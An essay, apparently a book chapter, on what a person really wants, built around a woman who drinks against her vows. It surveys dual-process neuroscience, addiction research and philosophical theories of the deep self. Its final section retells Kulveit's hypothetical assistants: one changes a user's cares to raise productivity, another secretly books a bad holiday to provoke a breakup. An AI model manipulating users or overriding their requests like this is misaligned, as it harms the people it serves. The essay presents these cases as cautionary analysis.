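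Castro-Rodrigues and Akam (2022) gave people a simplified version of the task without explaining its structure. After three sessions of 300 rounds, only 10 of 67 healthy volunteers showed signs of planning. The researchers then explained the structure to 41 of the others, and 21 of them began to plan, compared with one of the 16 who got no explanation. Models of planners with mistaken beliefs fitted the earlier choices worse than the standard models did. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder were less likely to start planning from experience alone, but the explanation helped them about as much as everyone else.

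Even in the first session, the volunteers pressed the next key faster after a common transition than after a rare one (about 400 milliseconds versus 514). They had learned something about the structure of the game that they did not yet use in their choices. A short explanation can change w, so it is not a fixed trait that determines how much a person relies on planning rather than habit.

"Habit" is also an imprecise name for model-free learning. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* points out that a true habit continues whatever its outcome, whereas rewards drive model-free learning. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people and found that their learning was best explained by working memory combined with a slower, habit-like process, neither of which works like a standard reinforcement learner. In *Goals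 and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) describe reflective and reflexive choice as two ends of what is probably a spectrum.

There is good evidence that people sometimes act on a forecast and sometimes repeat what worked before, but much weaker evidence that each person has three separate systems, each with its own complete ranking. A theory that identifies preferences with the output of one system needs something closer to the second claim.

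### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that wanting and liking depend on partly separate processes in the brain. This could explain why Ana drinks on two evenings out of three even though she rates the pleasure of drinking at three out of ten.

In an experiment published in 1998, Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains that are important for reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when sugar water was put into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats do. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is necessary for *wanting*, the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts, but not for *liking*, the pleasure of having it. Lip-licking is only an indirect measure of pleasure, but a rat that enjoyed nothing would be unlikely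 to react normally to sugar.

Their theory of addiction holds that repeated drug use makes the wanting process oversensitive to the drug and its cues, while liking stays the same or declines. Some of the human evidence comes from a 1991 experiment by Richard Lamb and colleagues, in which volunteers with a history of heroin use could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. They kept working for a dose of morphine so low that they rated its effects no higher than a placebo's, but not for the placebo itself. In later studies, temporarily lowering people's dopamine reduced their craving for cocaine without reducing the high they reported. These studies were small, and ratings can miss a faint pleasure. But together with the animal work, they make it plausible that someone can work hard for a drug they hardly enjoy.

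A rival theory holds that drug use begins as a means to an end and gradually becomes a habit that continues regardless of its consequences. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a 2026 study, describes the evidence for this in humans as mixed. Ana's case fits the wanting theory somewhat better, because a pure habit would not require a craving.

Bernheim and Rangel would discard her choices on evenings when she passes the shop if passing it made her misjudge how much she would enjoy the wine. On Berridge and Robinson's theory, it need not, because she may know the wine will be a three out of ten and still buy it.

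Wanting of this kind can also respond to new circumstances. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of very salty water, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. They then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had only ever tasted the salt as unpleasant. A stored average of past experience would have kept them away. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue from such experiments that Pavlovian responses can involve their own model-based evaluation, so a craving may come from a system that takes account of outcomes.

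### Muehlhauser's hidden utility function

Muehlhauser, who then led the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, hoped that neuroscience might simplify the idea of extrapolated volition. People's choices violate the axioms of rational choice, so no utility function fits them. But the violations might arise because two computationally simpler systems interfere with a third, the model-based system, which does have something like a utility function. This "hidden" function would show in people's choices if the model-based system acted alone. Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might accept an extrapolation of that system's preferences as his own values and reject the output of the other two, which he called "dumb systems". He added that nobody yet knew how the systems combine, or whether the model-based one has coherent preferences.

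We can model Ana this way with invented numbers, where a positive number favours drinking. Suppose her model-based system assigns drinking −3, because it takes account of her health and her sister, and her model-free system assigns it +2. Her Pavlovian system assigns it +4 when she has passed the shop and 0 when she has not. If the three values simply add up, the total is +3 on evenings when she passes the shop and −1 on other evenings, which matches her behaviour. If her preference is the total, it reverses depending on whether she passes the shop. Muehlhauser would count only the −3 and conclude that she prefers to abstain every evening.

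Yudkowsky distrusted this result because it was appealing. Keeping only the part with the coherent utility function would make the problem so much easier that he expected someone to object, "Ha ha! Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" Some of Muehlhauser's readers gave examples that support this worry. One said that the calculating part of his mind would have no difficulty with killing a million people to save a million and ten, and that what held him back felt like an aversion. Another suspected that people get much of their fun from unplanned actions, so a world built to the planner's specifications might be one we want today but won't enjoy tomorrow.

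It is harder to explain where the model-based system's final goals come from. A planner predicts outcomes, but something has to determine how good each outcome is. In the two-step task, the experimenters supplied the goal by offering money, and both model-based and model-free learning were directed at earning it. Dayan notes that all three systems could share a single utility function for outcomes and still make different choices. They would then be pursuing the same aim in different ways. An animal that predicts the cheese will make it sick will stop pressing the lever only if it finds sickness bad, and it did not learn that by planning.

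The proposal therefore works best when the systems share an aim and one has better information. If a café has changed hands and Ana's habit still takes her there for coffee she no longer likes, her model-based system is the better guide to what she wants, much as Fred's real wish was for the box with the diamond. The proposal helps much less when the systems' aims conflict. Ana could use the same planning ability to get round the delivery blocker. If she values relief from her craving most at seven o'clock, a model-based calculation may well favour the wine.

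Muehlhauser's reason for rejecting the other two systems also comes from outside neuroscience. He expects to reject them "upon reflection", so the reflective self would be choosing the system that represents it. Brain research might then help locate what a person endorses, but the endorsement would still determine which system counts as holding the person's real preferences.

### Byrnes on hunger and justice

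Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motivation, argues in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, an essay in a 2024 series, that the goals people endorse and the urges they disown have the same kind of origin. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin. Neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, detect it and make food more attractive. Byrnes holds that the desire for justice depends in a fundamentally similar way on other neurons in the hypothalamus, probably only a centimetre or two away. People who learn about ghrelin may feel that the hormone is manipulating them and that they do not really want the food, but if having such a cause made hunger alien to them, it would make the desire for justice alien too.

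The evidence for the two halves of this comparison is very unequal. Biologists understand a good deal about hunger, but Byrnes admits that it is nearly impossible to measure anything about the human hypothalamus, and he infers the circuits behind social motives largely from general arguments. Still, a simple argument supports him. Planning can explain why someone who wants justice also wants a good lawyer, but it cannot explain every desire, because a chain of reasons has to end in something that seems good without a further reason. His comparison requires only that something in the brain, wherever it is, makes that last thing seem good.

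In Byrnes's account, thoughts have *valence*, meaning they are roughly motivating or demotivating. People keep a thought with positive valence and start planning how to make it happen, while a thought with negative valence gives way to others. For example, someone may find the idea of driving to the beach motivating, but it reminds him of sitting in traffic, which he finds demotivating, so he stays at home.

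When thoughts of oneself doing something, such as "I am getting out of bed", regularly have positive valence, people explain the pattern by supposing that an inner agent wants to do it. Byrnes calls this agent the *active self*. He thinks it is part of the brain's model of itself, and that nothing in the brain corresponds to it. In that model, the active self's wants have no earlier causes, so learning about ghrelin or neurons feels like a threat to them.

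### Why it is hard to get out of bed

Byrnes applies this to a man who says that he wants to get out of bed but can't, because the pillow is so soft. Byrnes finds two patterns here, where the ordinary understanding is that the man wants to get up and an outside force, the comfort of the pillow, is stopping him. Thoughts such as "myself getting out of bed" have positive valence, and so do thoughts about the feeling of the pillow. Both patterns have causes, and both make some behaviour more likely. The man attributes only the first to himself, because only those thoughts include him.

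Each pattern can lead to planning, so the two sides are evenly matched so far. The thought of catching his train may lead the man to promise himself a caffè mocha at the station if he gets there early, while the thought of the pillow may lead him to look for reasons why five more minutes would do no harm.

But long and complicated plans usually involve thinking about oneself, and this favours getting up. Byrnes gives the example of someone trying to quit smoking. The idea of a cigarette appeals to him, so he thinks of ways to get one. He could drive to a friend's house, where the smell of smoke would help him overcome his commitment to quit. But to make this plan, he has to think of himself as someone who is about to break his commitment. That thought has negative valence and may end the plan. He could still take a cigarette through a quick series of steps that didn't make him think about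 himself.

Byrnes explains willpower in the same terms, as deliberately holding the thought of getting up at the centre of attention to keep out thoughts of the pillow. He thinks this sometimes fails because people have an innate drive to avoid controlling their attention. Suppose the thought of getting up has a valence of +3. Holding it firmly enough to keep out thoughts of the pillow might subtract 2 on a good morning, which leaves +1, and the man gets up. When he is tired it might subtract 4, which leaves −1, and he gives up. If he holds the thought more loosely to save effort, he starts thinking about the pillow again. Byrnes presents this drive as a hypothesis, and he doesn't think anyone has done the experiment that would measure it.

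### What remains of the deliberative self

If Byrnes is right, the deliberative self is one of the brain's mechanisms and cannot produce wants independently of the others, such as the hypothalamus and learned associations. That would rule out a popular defence of considered judgment, that conscious goals come from the person while urges merely happen to them.

The philosophers who treated reflection as authoritative mostly did not rely on that defence. Bratman explicitly rejected the need for a little person in the head, and Frankfurt accepted that outside causes could produce a person's endorsements. Their theories need a difference between endorsed and unendorsed desires, and Byrnes's account contains one. On his account, some goals remain attractive when a person thinks of themselves pursuing them, while others lose their appeal. This is close to Frankfurt's distinction, but it relies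 on the valence of a thought about oneself instead of a second-order volition. It also helps to explain why Ana could install a delivery blocker to stay sober, while her craving mostly leads to short trips to the shop.

Hinchman's unwilling addict, who plans steadily to satisfy a desire he rejects, is a difficult case for Byrnes's account. It holds that when someone plans this skilfully, he almost always finds the thought of himself reaching the goal attractive, at least at that moment. Byrnes could say that the addict's attitude changes from hour to hour, so that he approves of the drug while he plans and disowns it afterwards. Some addicts may well be like this. But if others feel disgusted with themselves throughout and still plan well, the ability to plan is a poor sign of what a person endorses.

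Byrnes's account also does not explain why the more reflective pattern should count as what someone wants. That pattern is more effective because it has better access to long-range planning, but a craving with the same access would not be more truly Ana's own. A defender of considered judgment can answer that Ana has to decide how to live, and can do so only by thinking about herself and her options. This is a reason to respect her conclusions, but not a finding about her brain. Someone who gives equal standing to every pattern with positive valence can reply that thoughts about oneself are also biased, since the drive to be liked and admired, which Byrnes considers innate, may affect how attractive those thoughts seem.

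## Unconscious goals and the whole person

A person's wish to be admired could make some thoughts about themselves attractive, and it could also determine which ideals they have without their noticing. If that wish is as much a part of the person as their ideals are, asking only about the ideals leaves out part of the person.

### Dai's two agents

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) described a simple imaginary agent to test proposals for extracting a person's preferences. The agent has a "master" that stands for the unconscious mind and a "slave" that stands for the conscious mind. The master wants health, sex, status and power, but only the slave decides what the agent says and does. The master controls the slave by giving it pleasure and pain, and by changing which things it wants as ends in themselves. The slave wants pleasure, freedom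 from pain, and whatever else the master currently makes it want.

For example, the master might make the slave obsessed with number theory to win status as a mathematician. Years later, the slave suddenly feels that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it should go into politics and philanthropy, unaware that the master has found a better route to status.

The model explains several familiar things about people. The agent sincerely denies seeking status, because the part that speaks doesn't know about the goal. It sincerely says it wants power only to help others, but once its power is secure, it often loses interest in helping them. Its hobbies can be anything from model trains to astronomy, and can change for no apparent reason. It likes pleasure but refuses to have its brain's pleasure centres stimulated all day, without quite knowing why. The master has given it this aversion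 because someone in that state would have little chance of sex, status or power.

These explanations are fairly easy to produce, since almost any new interest could be a hidden route to status. One reader objected that mathematics is an implausible route, and suggested that people tend to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages. The same reader pointed out that if a master could withhold pain whenever it was useless, torture would not hurt. Both points suggest a set of fairly rigid mechanisms rather than the planner Dai describes. The model also leaves out akrasia, as Dai says, so it does not directly explain Ana's evenings.

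Dai's main question was whose preferences one should extract from such an agent. If we treat it as one individual, the master's goals seem to be its real goals, and its love of number theory only a means to them. Any complex mind has subroutines with their own goals, which we would not normally count as what the mind really wants. But the slave subroutine is conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. It also runs the agent's life from day to day and could even defeat the master. For example, a slave that currently valued altruism could build a powerful altruistic AI and switch it on before the master removed the altruism.

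If we extract only the slave's preferences, the result depends on when we do it. We would record a love of number theory during the agent's years in mathematics and a love of politics later. One reader replied that chance often determines whom people fall in love with, and they do not love the person any less for it. That is a good answer to a worry about where preferences come from, but it helps less with the number theorist, whose preference also vanishes when the master's circumstances change.

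The remaining candidate is a compromise between the two parts. Dai attributed this idea to the economist Robin Hanson and said he did not really understand it.

### Evolution and the individual's motives

Another objection to the model is that the master is really evolution, which is not part of anyone's mind. Yudkowsky took a similar view in the discussion of Dai's post. He called people "slaves with dead masters", meaning that evolution left behind mechanisms that serve no coherent purpose outside the environment in which they evolved. He felt no sympathy for such a master, but he granted that the subconscious influences are a critical part of the slave and that nobody could cut them out.

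Dai answered that he had meant the unconscious parts of an individual mind, and Hanson had read him that way too. Dai also asked what else could be changing people's interests in such an apparently purposeful way.

In an exchange between two other readers, one mentioned Isaac Newton as someone who gained a great deal of status from mathematics, and the other answered that he never had children. That is a good objection to counting reproductive success as one of Newton's preferences merely because evolution favours it. It is no objection to counting an unconscious desire for status, if he had one, because he satisfied that desire without having children.

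A later proposal, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, gives evolution a more limited role. It would use a theory of which moral intuitions humans evolved, and why, to help define human values and identify cases where those intuitions misfire. According to the proposal, the intuitions rank some outcomes but leave many others unranked. The proposal also concerns mechanisms that all humans share, so it could explain little about how Ana's preferences differ from her sister's.

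### Taylor's definition of values

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, locates values in the individual brain. She assumes it contains one or more approximate utility maximisers, processes that choose roughly as if to get the highest expected score on some scale. She defines a person's values as what these processes approximately maximise. On this definition, Ana's vows and her drinking are both evidence of her values rather than the values themselves.

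Taylor's main argument is that people often misreport their preferences under social pressure, sometimes without realising it. The values people profess have changed more over the centuries than human genes have, and adults profess more culturally specific values than children do. At the end of George Orwell's *1984*, the hero says after torture that he loves Big Brother, and nobody should treat this as his preference. Taylor accepts that upbringing may also change the maximisers' goals, but expects it to change people's statements more, because statements are easier to fake.

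One reader replied that people mostly learn their values and express them in language, so a program could capture them by learning to predict people's judgments from many examples. Most human values are probably not built in, since our species has produced both the Jains, who try not to harm any living thing, and Genghis Khan's Mongols. Another argued that socialisation changes people's actual goals and doesn't just train them to pretend.

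Taylor answered that such a program would learn what people *would say* about their values. Nobody has a list of correct answers to train it on, because values are states of mind. She thought learning the values themselves would require something closer to inferring a person's goals from a model of how that person plans.

Taylor's critics are right that a learned value need not be fake. If Ana plans her life around her grandmother's ideal of sobriety, a maximiser in Taylor's sense has Ana's sobriety as a goal. Taylor mentions that children reportedly are not afraid of snakes at first but easily learn the fear from other people, while they do not learn to fear flowers in the same way. Many values could combine upbringing and inborn tendencies in a similar way.

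But predicting judgments does not solve Taylor's problem. If Ana makes her vows only to please her sister, a perfect predictor will predict every vow without revealing that she does not care about sobriety. Taylor's own definition has a different weakness, because it relies on maximisers that nobody has yet identified. If there are several and they disagree, the definition also gives Ana several sets of values and no way to choose among them.

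### Huckleberry Finn

One can count unconscious motives as a person's own without assuming separate agents in the brain. *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (Alexander, 2010) expanded Dai's model, and one reader objected that she identified with her "whole, single, undivided mind". She was aware of some of its activity and unaware of the rest, but saw no reason to assign the two to different systems.

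Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (1999) developed a theory along these lines in *Praise, blame and the whole self*. It begins with inverse akrasia, their term for doing the right thing while believing that it is wrong. Their best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy of 13 or 14, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) retells the crucial scene. Jim expects to be free soon and talks about rescuing his wife and children. Huck feels tormented by guilt for helping to steal Jim from his owner, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth, cannot get the words out, and says that the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames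 his upbringing.

The case is awkward for the reflective view because Huck judges that he ought to turn Jim in, and is ashamed that he lacks the courage. If his judgment determines what he really wants, as the reflective view holds, then his loyalty to Jim is an intrusion, like an unwilling addict's craving. Watson could set aside a woman's guilt about divorce because she saw, on reflection, no reason to stay married, but Huck thinks his conscience is right, so Watson could not set it aside in the same way.

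The philosopher Jonathan Bennett read the scene as a contest in which sympathy beats bad principles. Arpaly thinks that Huck is also responding to reasons. During the journey he keeps noticing things that show Jim is a person like himself, though he never consciously draws that conclusion. Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* quotes Arpaly and Schroeder, who call Huck "a good boy with his heart in the right place".

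A person's care can still be their own even if they can't stop caring. Frankfurt, who gave reflection great authority, said the same about parents who cannot stop loving their children. This answers an objection described in Metapsychology's review of Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue*, that Huck might say he does not even want to be nice to Jim and simply can't help it.

Clarke has a stronger objection, based on the end of the novel. Jim is a prisoner in a cabin, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could free him easily, but they spend three weeks on it because Tom wants a romantic escape. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats that bite him. Huck raises practical objections to some of Tom's plans but shows no concern about the harm, and he is pleased with how well the candlestick works. Even on the raft, Jim's plan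 to free his children had made Huck feel sorry for their owner. Clarke concludes that Huck's sympathies cannot reliably correct his principles, because the principles often shape them.

Clarke's evidence weakens Arpaly's claim that Huck has recognised Jim as a person more than it weakens the claim that Huck wants Jim to be free. Huck can want Jim's freedom and still be callous about his suffering. Before Tom arrives, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, then tears it up and declares himself willing to go to hell. The evidence does show that what a person has consciously accepted can influence the preferences that come from their unconscious motives.

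Readers may also side with Huck's sympathy because it is better than his principles, but that doesn't make it more his own. Suppose another boy had humane principles and a deep, lasting enjoyment of cruelty. If Huck's sympathy is his own because it is deep, then this boy's enjoyment of cruelty is his own for the same reason.

### Integration and caring

Arpaly and Schroeder argue that an action expresses the whole self to the extent that the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated into the person's overall personality. Beliefs and desires are well integrated if they are deep and do not conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. It makes no difference whether they come from reason or appetite. A craving that fits the rest of a person's life could therefore be more their own than a principle that does not.

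The philosopher Chandra Sripada has a more detailed theory, on which a person's deep self consists of what the person cares about. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, sets out the four marks of a care:

- It motivates a person to pursue something for its own sake.
- The person wants to go on caring, and would feel a loss if the care disappeared.
- It disposes the person to judge its object favourably.
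- It brings emotions that follow the object's fortunes, such as joy when a loved one does well and sadness when their plans fail.

A medical student may want to catch a bus to get to a class she needs for her degree, but she cares about relieving suffering. Frankfurt also thought that caring about something involves wanting to go on wanting it. Unlike Frankfurt, Sripada doesn't think an action requires reflection to express a care, so a young child who comforts a crying parent can express one.

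People can also be wrong about what they care about. Sripada imagines a man with a puritanical upbringing who believes he cares about sexual propriety. But nothing in his mind has the four marks of such a care, and he may really care about pleasing his family and church.

An action expresses a care only if the care favours that action. Helping to cause the action is not enough. A father who worries about his missing son gets a headache and takes an aspirin. His love for his son helped cause him to take the aspirin, but taking it does not express that love. In another of Sripada's examples, a film director feels only jealousy when his son wins a prize. The jealousy expresses how much he cares about his own success, whether or not he approves of it.

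Rudy-Hiller objects to this theory by imagining a different Huck, who has the same feelings for Jim but overcomes them and turns him in. This Huck acts on a judgment he absorbed from his society, which reflects nothing he cares about. He still seems blameworthy, so people can be responsible for actions that do not express their deep selves. Reis-Dennis similarly argues in *Responsibility and the shallow self* that blame can be justified even when an action reveals nothing significant about a person's deep self.

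These are serious objections to Sripada's theory as an account of responsibility, which is what he meant it to be. They leave open whether cares determine what a person wants. Rudy-Hiller's example even depends on the second Huck acting against what truly matters to him while doing what he thinks is right.

### Compulsion and addiction

If every motive counted as fully the person's own, the urge to wash one's hands 50 times a day would count too. The whole-person theories avoid this by testing motives for depth or care. The person who felt compelled to touch a red dish for a parent's sake may well have a concern for the parent that has all four marks of a care, but touching the dish has value only as protection against a danger the person knows is unreal. An observer should therefore infer a preference for the parent's safety but not for touching dishes.

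Addiction is a harder case for Sripada's view. He says that Frankfurt's unwilling addict cares about pleasure, as most people do, but cares much more about his health and relationships, so taking the drug does not express his deep self. Yet he also says that a dieter who cares deeply about her health but gives in to cake expresses a real part of herself, such as self-indulgence, because a person's cares can conflict and can include faults. It is unclear why the addict's love of pleasure should not count in the same way. Rudy-Hiller observes that one can almost always redescribe an action so that it seems to come from some care.

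Many real addicts seem to care about the drug. McConnell quotes one who loved using and disliked only what came with it, and another who counted two years on heroin among the best of his life. Even people who want to recover often feel a sense of loss at the thought of giving up being high. Their relapses would express their deep selves by Sripada's criteria, which McConnell finds hard to accept given how miserable their lives are. He suggests three possible repairs. One could treat cares as less authentic when a drug produces them through abnormal surges of dopamine, hold people less responsible for acting on a care that clashes with most of their others, or give more weight to stable cares than to those that come and go. For example, someone might value being high in the evening and completely reject it the next day.

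The second repair is close to Arpaly and Schroeder's theory. *Craving and Control* (2023) likewise argues that addicts can lack responsibility partly because their craving is not properly integrated into them as persons. However, misery alone is poor evidence that a care is inauthentic. People can be miserable because they love someone who treats them badly, and they still love that person.

### Implicit prejudice

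Many people who sincerely reject racism show signs of prejudice on tests that leave little time to think. *Am I A Racist?* describes the best known, the implicit association test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Most white Americans respond faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words and white faces with pleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Scores on another test of implicit attitudes helped predict who would not vote for Barack Obama in 2008, even after researchers controlled for openly stated prejudice.

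If unconscious motives are as much a person's own as conscious ones, these people might seem to have racist preferences without knowing it. Whether they do depends largely on what kind of mental state an implicit attitude is. In one experiment, participants learned that one unfamiliar group had mostly behaved well and another badly, and then heard that the experimenters had mixed up the groups. Their stated opinions reversed, but their implicit attitudes did not. In another, people were reluctant to use sugar from a jar labelled "not poison". Implicit attitudes respond to evidence much less than beliefs do, but they are not simple associations either. People will pay extra for a jumper that a celebrity has worn, and less if it has since been washed, although most people associate washing with good things. *Am I A Racist?* places implicit attitudes between beliefs and associations, and concludes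 that it would be misleading to call a sincere egalitarian with such attitudes a racist, though such a person is not entirely free of blame.

Whole-person theories can support a similar conclusion. An egalitarian who would be glad to lose an implicit bias, and makes no judgments in its favour, does not care about what it favours. The bias also conflicts with many of his deeper attitudes. Suppose another man has the same score on an implicit bias test, but also avoids Black colleagues, laughs at racist jokes and feels nothing when he sees discrimination. His bias fits his other attitudes and behaviour, and may well be his own even if he denies it. In a discussion of *Implicitness and the Self*, a philosophy teacher uses Sripada's theory to conclude that people are responsible for biased behaviour if it expresses what they care about. Whitaker, in *Owning Our Implicit Attitudes*, also prefers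 to judge implicit attitudes by how far they are integrated into a person's character.

The drawback of this answer is that motives no longer count equally. The same test applies to conscious and unconscious motives, and some of each kind fail it. The egalitarian's bias counts as foreign to him largely because of his considered commitment to equality. His deliberative self can no longer rule out a motive on its own, but it remains a large part of the personality into which other motives must fit.

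### The whole-person model of Ana

In a whole-person model of Ana, her morning vows are tested as strictly as her craving. If she would happily take a pill that removed the craving, and feels no loss at the thought, the craving lacks at least one mark of a care. But if she would feel only relief on hearing that her sister no longer minded her drinking, she may not care about sobriety either, and may resemble the man who only thought he cared about sexual propriety. Buying the app without telling anyone would be some evidence that she does care about sobriety.

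We can keep the strengths from the reflective model of Ana and give each motive an integration score from 0 to 1. A motive's weight in her preferences is its strength times its score. Arpaly and Schroeder offer no such formula, and the numbers here are invented. Her desire to stop has strength 4, her liking for the taste 1, and her craving 5 on evenings when she passes the shop. If their integration scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, abstaining beats drinking by 3.2 to 1.1. From the strengths alone, we would still predict that she drinks on those evenings. If she makes her vows mostly for her sister's sake, the score for her desire to stop might fall to 0.2, and drinking would then be slightly ahead, by 1.1 to 0.8.

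The model can also include motives that Ana has never mentioned. Suppose the shop is next to a café where she used to meet her friends, and she phones one of them on most evenings when she drinks but hardly ever on other evenings. What she calls her craving may then be mostly loneliness. If 3 of its 5 points are a desire for company with an integration score of 0.9, and the other 2 are a craving with a score of 0.1, the weights favour drinking by 3.5 to 3.2, even though her statements and her drinking are the same as before.

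But Ana can have company without wine. Phoning a friend and staying sober for the evening would satisfy both her desire for company and her desire to stop drinking, which have a combined weight of 5.9. An assistant that had noticed the pattern could suggest the call at seven, whereas one that relied only on her vows would leave the bottle off the order and do nothing about her loneliness.

This is the main advantage of looking beyond what Ana endorses, but it is also risky, because an observer can attribute almost any hidden motive to her. The loneliness hypothesis at least predicts that she will drink less on evenings when a friend visits, even if she has walked past the shop. She may also recognise the motive when the assistant mentions it. If she denies it but the prediction holds, then on the whole-person view company is still among the things she wants, while a defender of considered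 judgment would ask whether she endorses wanting it.

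## Combining the parts of a mind instead of choosing one

Ana can satisfy both her wish for company and her wish to stop drinking by phoning a friend, but no such plan satisfies both her craving and her resolution. The theories considered so far settle a conflict like this by identifying which motive is really hers, or more hers than the other. On the compromise view, no part of her alone counts as Ana, so a model of what she wants should give every part some weight and seek the arrangement that serves them best overall.

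### Hanson's case for a deal

Robin Hanson's posts on his blog Overcoming Bias give a reason not to rely on conscious ideals alone to determine what a person really prefers. *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which finds high-minded explanations for what the company does but has limited influence over it. *Toward Honest Ideals* cites experiments in which romantic motives made women more helpful in public but not in private, and made men more helpful when they could look heroic or dominant. Hanson thinks people also follow their ideals more when doing so requires little sacrifice and when the people watching matter to them. He argues that this looks less like weakness of will than like a consistent plan to gain a good image for a reasonable sacrifice. If a company protected the environment only when the publicity was worth the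 cost, few people would say that it really cared about the environment but was easily distracted.

Hanson does not conclude that the hidden plan is the real person. When Alexander attributed something like that view to him in 2009, he replied that he had never argued that the unconscious is right and the conscious wrong. He wanted a compromise between the conflicting parts. Hanson's *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs* suggests that people may "contain an essential contradiction" that they do not want to admit. A reader objected that dieters know their short-term and long-term desires conflict, and often talk about it. Ana is more like the dieters, since she has never hidden her drinking from herself.

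Hanson's *Beware Commitment* describes a study of public policies and personal plans, such as a petrol price change or an exercise programme, where what people thought they should support conflicted with what they wanted to support. People supported the "should" option more when it would start in the distant future than as soon as possible. Hanson infers that people think idealistically about distant things and practically about near ones, so committing in advance gives the idealistic side more control. Ana's delivery blocker is one such commitment. But people rarely sign contracts that would punish them for failing to lose weight, which Hanson takes as a sign that they want to keep the practical side in charge. He describes the mind as an intricate compromise between the two sides and warns against crude attempts to let one win. To him, an AI built to follow humanity's best ideals forever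 would be an extreme example of such an attempt.

Hanson's evidence shows that people maintain a balance, but doesn't show that the balance is fair. Ana's craving might make her reluctant to sign a contract, as Alexander said about people who avoid stickK. A better argument for compromise is that both sides may do better under a deal than in a permanent struggle. When readers of Econlib (2009) debated Hanson's similar claim about groups, one objected that the winner of a conflict sometimes gets far more than a compromise would give, as the European settlers of North America did. Another replied that even a lopsided deal is better for the weaker side than losing a lopsided fight, but he assumed that someone could enforce the deal. If Ana agrees with herself to drink only on Saturdays, it is not obvious what would enforce the agreement.

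### Alexander's wildfires

In July 2011, Alexander replied to Hanson and other critics that it makes sense to negotiate only with something intelligent. A tornado, for example, cannot agree to spare real villages in exchange for decoys to destroy. He thought the unconscious responds to stimuli and rewards, not to deals. If he is right, keeping her promise on Saturday will not make Ana's craving subside on Sunday.

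He did not conclude that people should suppress every urge. Putting out every small forest fire lets fuel build up for a much larger one, so foresters now burn some land deliberately. Ana's Saturday wine could be a sensible policy for a similar reason, even if her urge to drink has no claim to fair treatment. It could also be a bad policy, since a rewarding glass on Saturday might strengthen the habit she is trying to weaken.

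This is a good argument against *negotiating* with an urge, but a helper can give weight to interests that cannot bargain, as parents do with a baby. Alexander therefore needs a second claim, that urges are not preferences at all. He supports it by imagining a dieter with a cookie in front of him. The dieter feels no urge to press a red button that would teleport a cookie from the shop into his stomach. He would happily press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies, even though he would then eat fewer of them. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that removed the wish.

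The red button proves little, because the dieter may want the taste of the cookie but not the cookie in his stomach. The green button is a better test, and it resembles Sripada's requirement that people want to go on caring about what they care about. But Alexander's readers found cases that are hard to classify. One pointed out that someone who wants heroin will invent new ways to get it, which a reflex could not do, but this reader would gladly have pressed a button to remove such a desire. Another avoided techniques against procrastination for fear that they might work. A third observed that the wish to browse a website is an intrusion before a job interview but welcome afterward.

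Another objection was that unconscious processes are not all on one side of a conflict. They include the processes that produce moral reactions, and philosophers often revise their principles when they lead to a conclusion that feels wrong. Alexander agreed that it would be better to distinguish desires that fit a person's self-image from those that do not. His view then relies on endorsement again, and it gives unconscious motives some weight as long as the person does not disown them.

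People can also examine an urge without agreeing to a compromise. *Internal Double Crux*, a guide to a technique for inner conflict, describes someone who believes that running is a better use of the afternoon than watching Netflix. The belief keeps them from enjoying the programme, but if they go running, they long to stop. The guide recommends considering each urge impartially before deciding that it is inappropriate. If Ana considered her craving this way, she might discover that it was mostly loneliness.

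### Kulveit's three targets

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks most plans for making an AI do what a person wants overlook how divided the person is. Kulveit's *The self-unalignment problem* (2023) presents a toy model of a person, with several parts that have different goals, a model of the world that the parts share, and a rule for combining those goals. Kulveit then distinguishes three possible aims for an AI serving this person.

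An AI could aim at the output of the rule that combines the parts, doing what the person asks for or approves. This neglects any part that the rule neglects, as an election can ignore a minority. A capable AI might also learn how the rule works and win more approval by changing the parts. Kulveit imagines a user who asks an assistant for help being more productive at work. The assistant works out that friends, family, sport and art take up much of the user's attention, and that the user would work more, at least for a while, if they stopped caring about these things. Even if the assistant can tell that the user does not really want this, it goes ahead because it is built to serve the request.

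Alternatively, the AI could serve the parts directly. It would learn what each part wants and replace the person's own rule for combining them with a better one, as a committee might replace a simple vote with careful bargaining. In Kulveit's example, a user wants a nice destination for a holiday with a partner. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue and concludes that only a fear of living alone keeps the couple together, and that on longer reflection the user would want to break up. So it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. The assistant might be right about all the user's motives, but it has taken over a decision the user didn't ask it to make.

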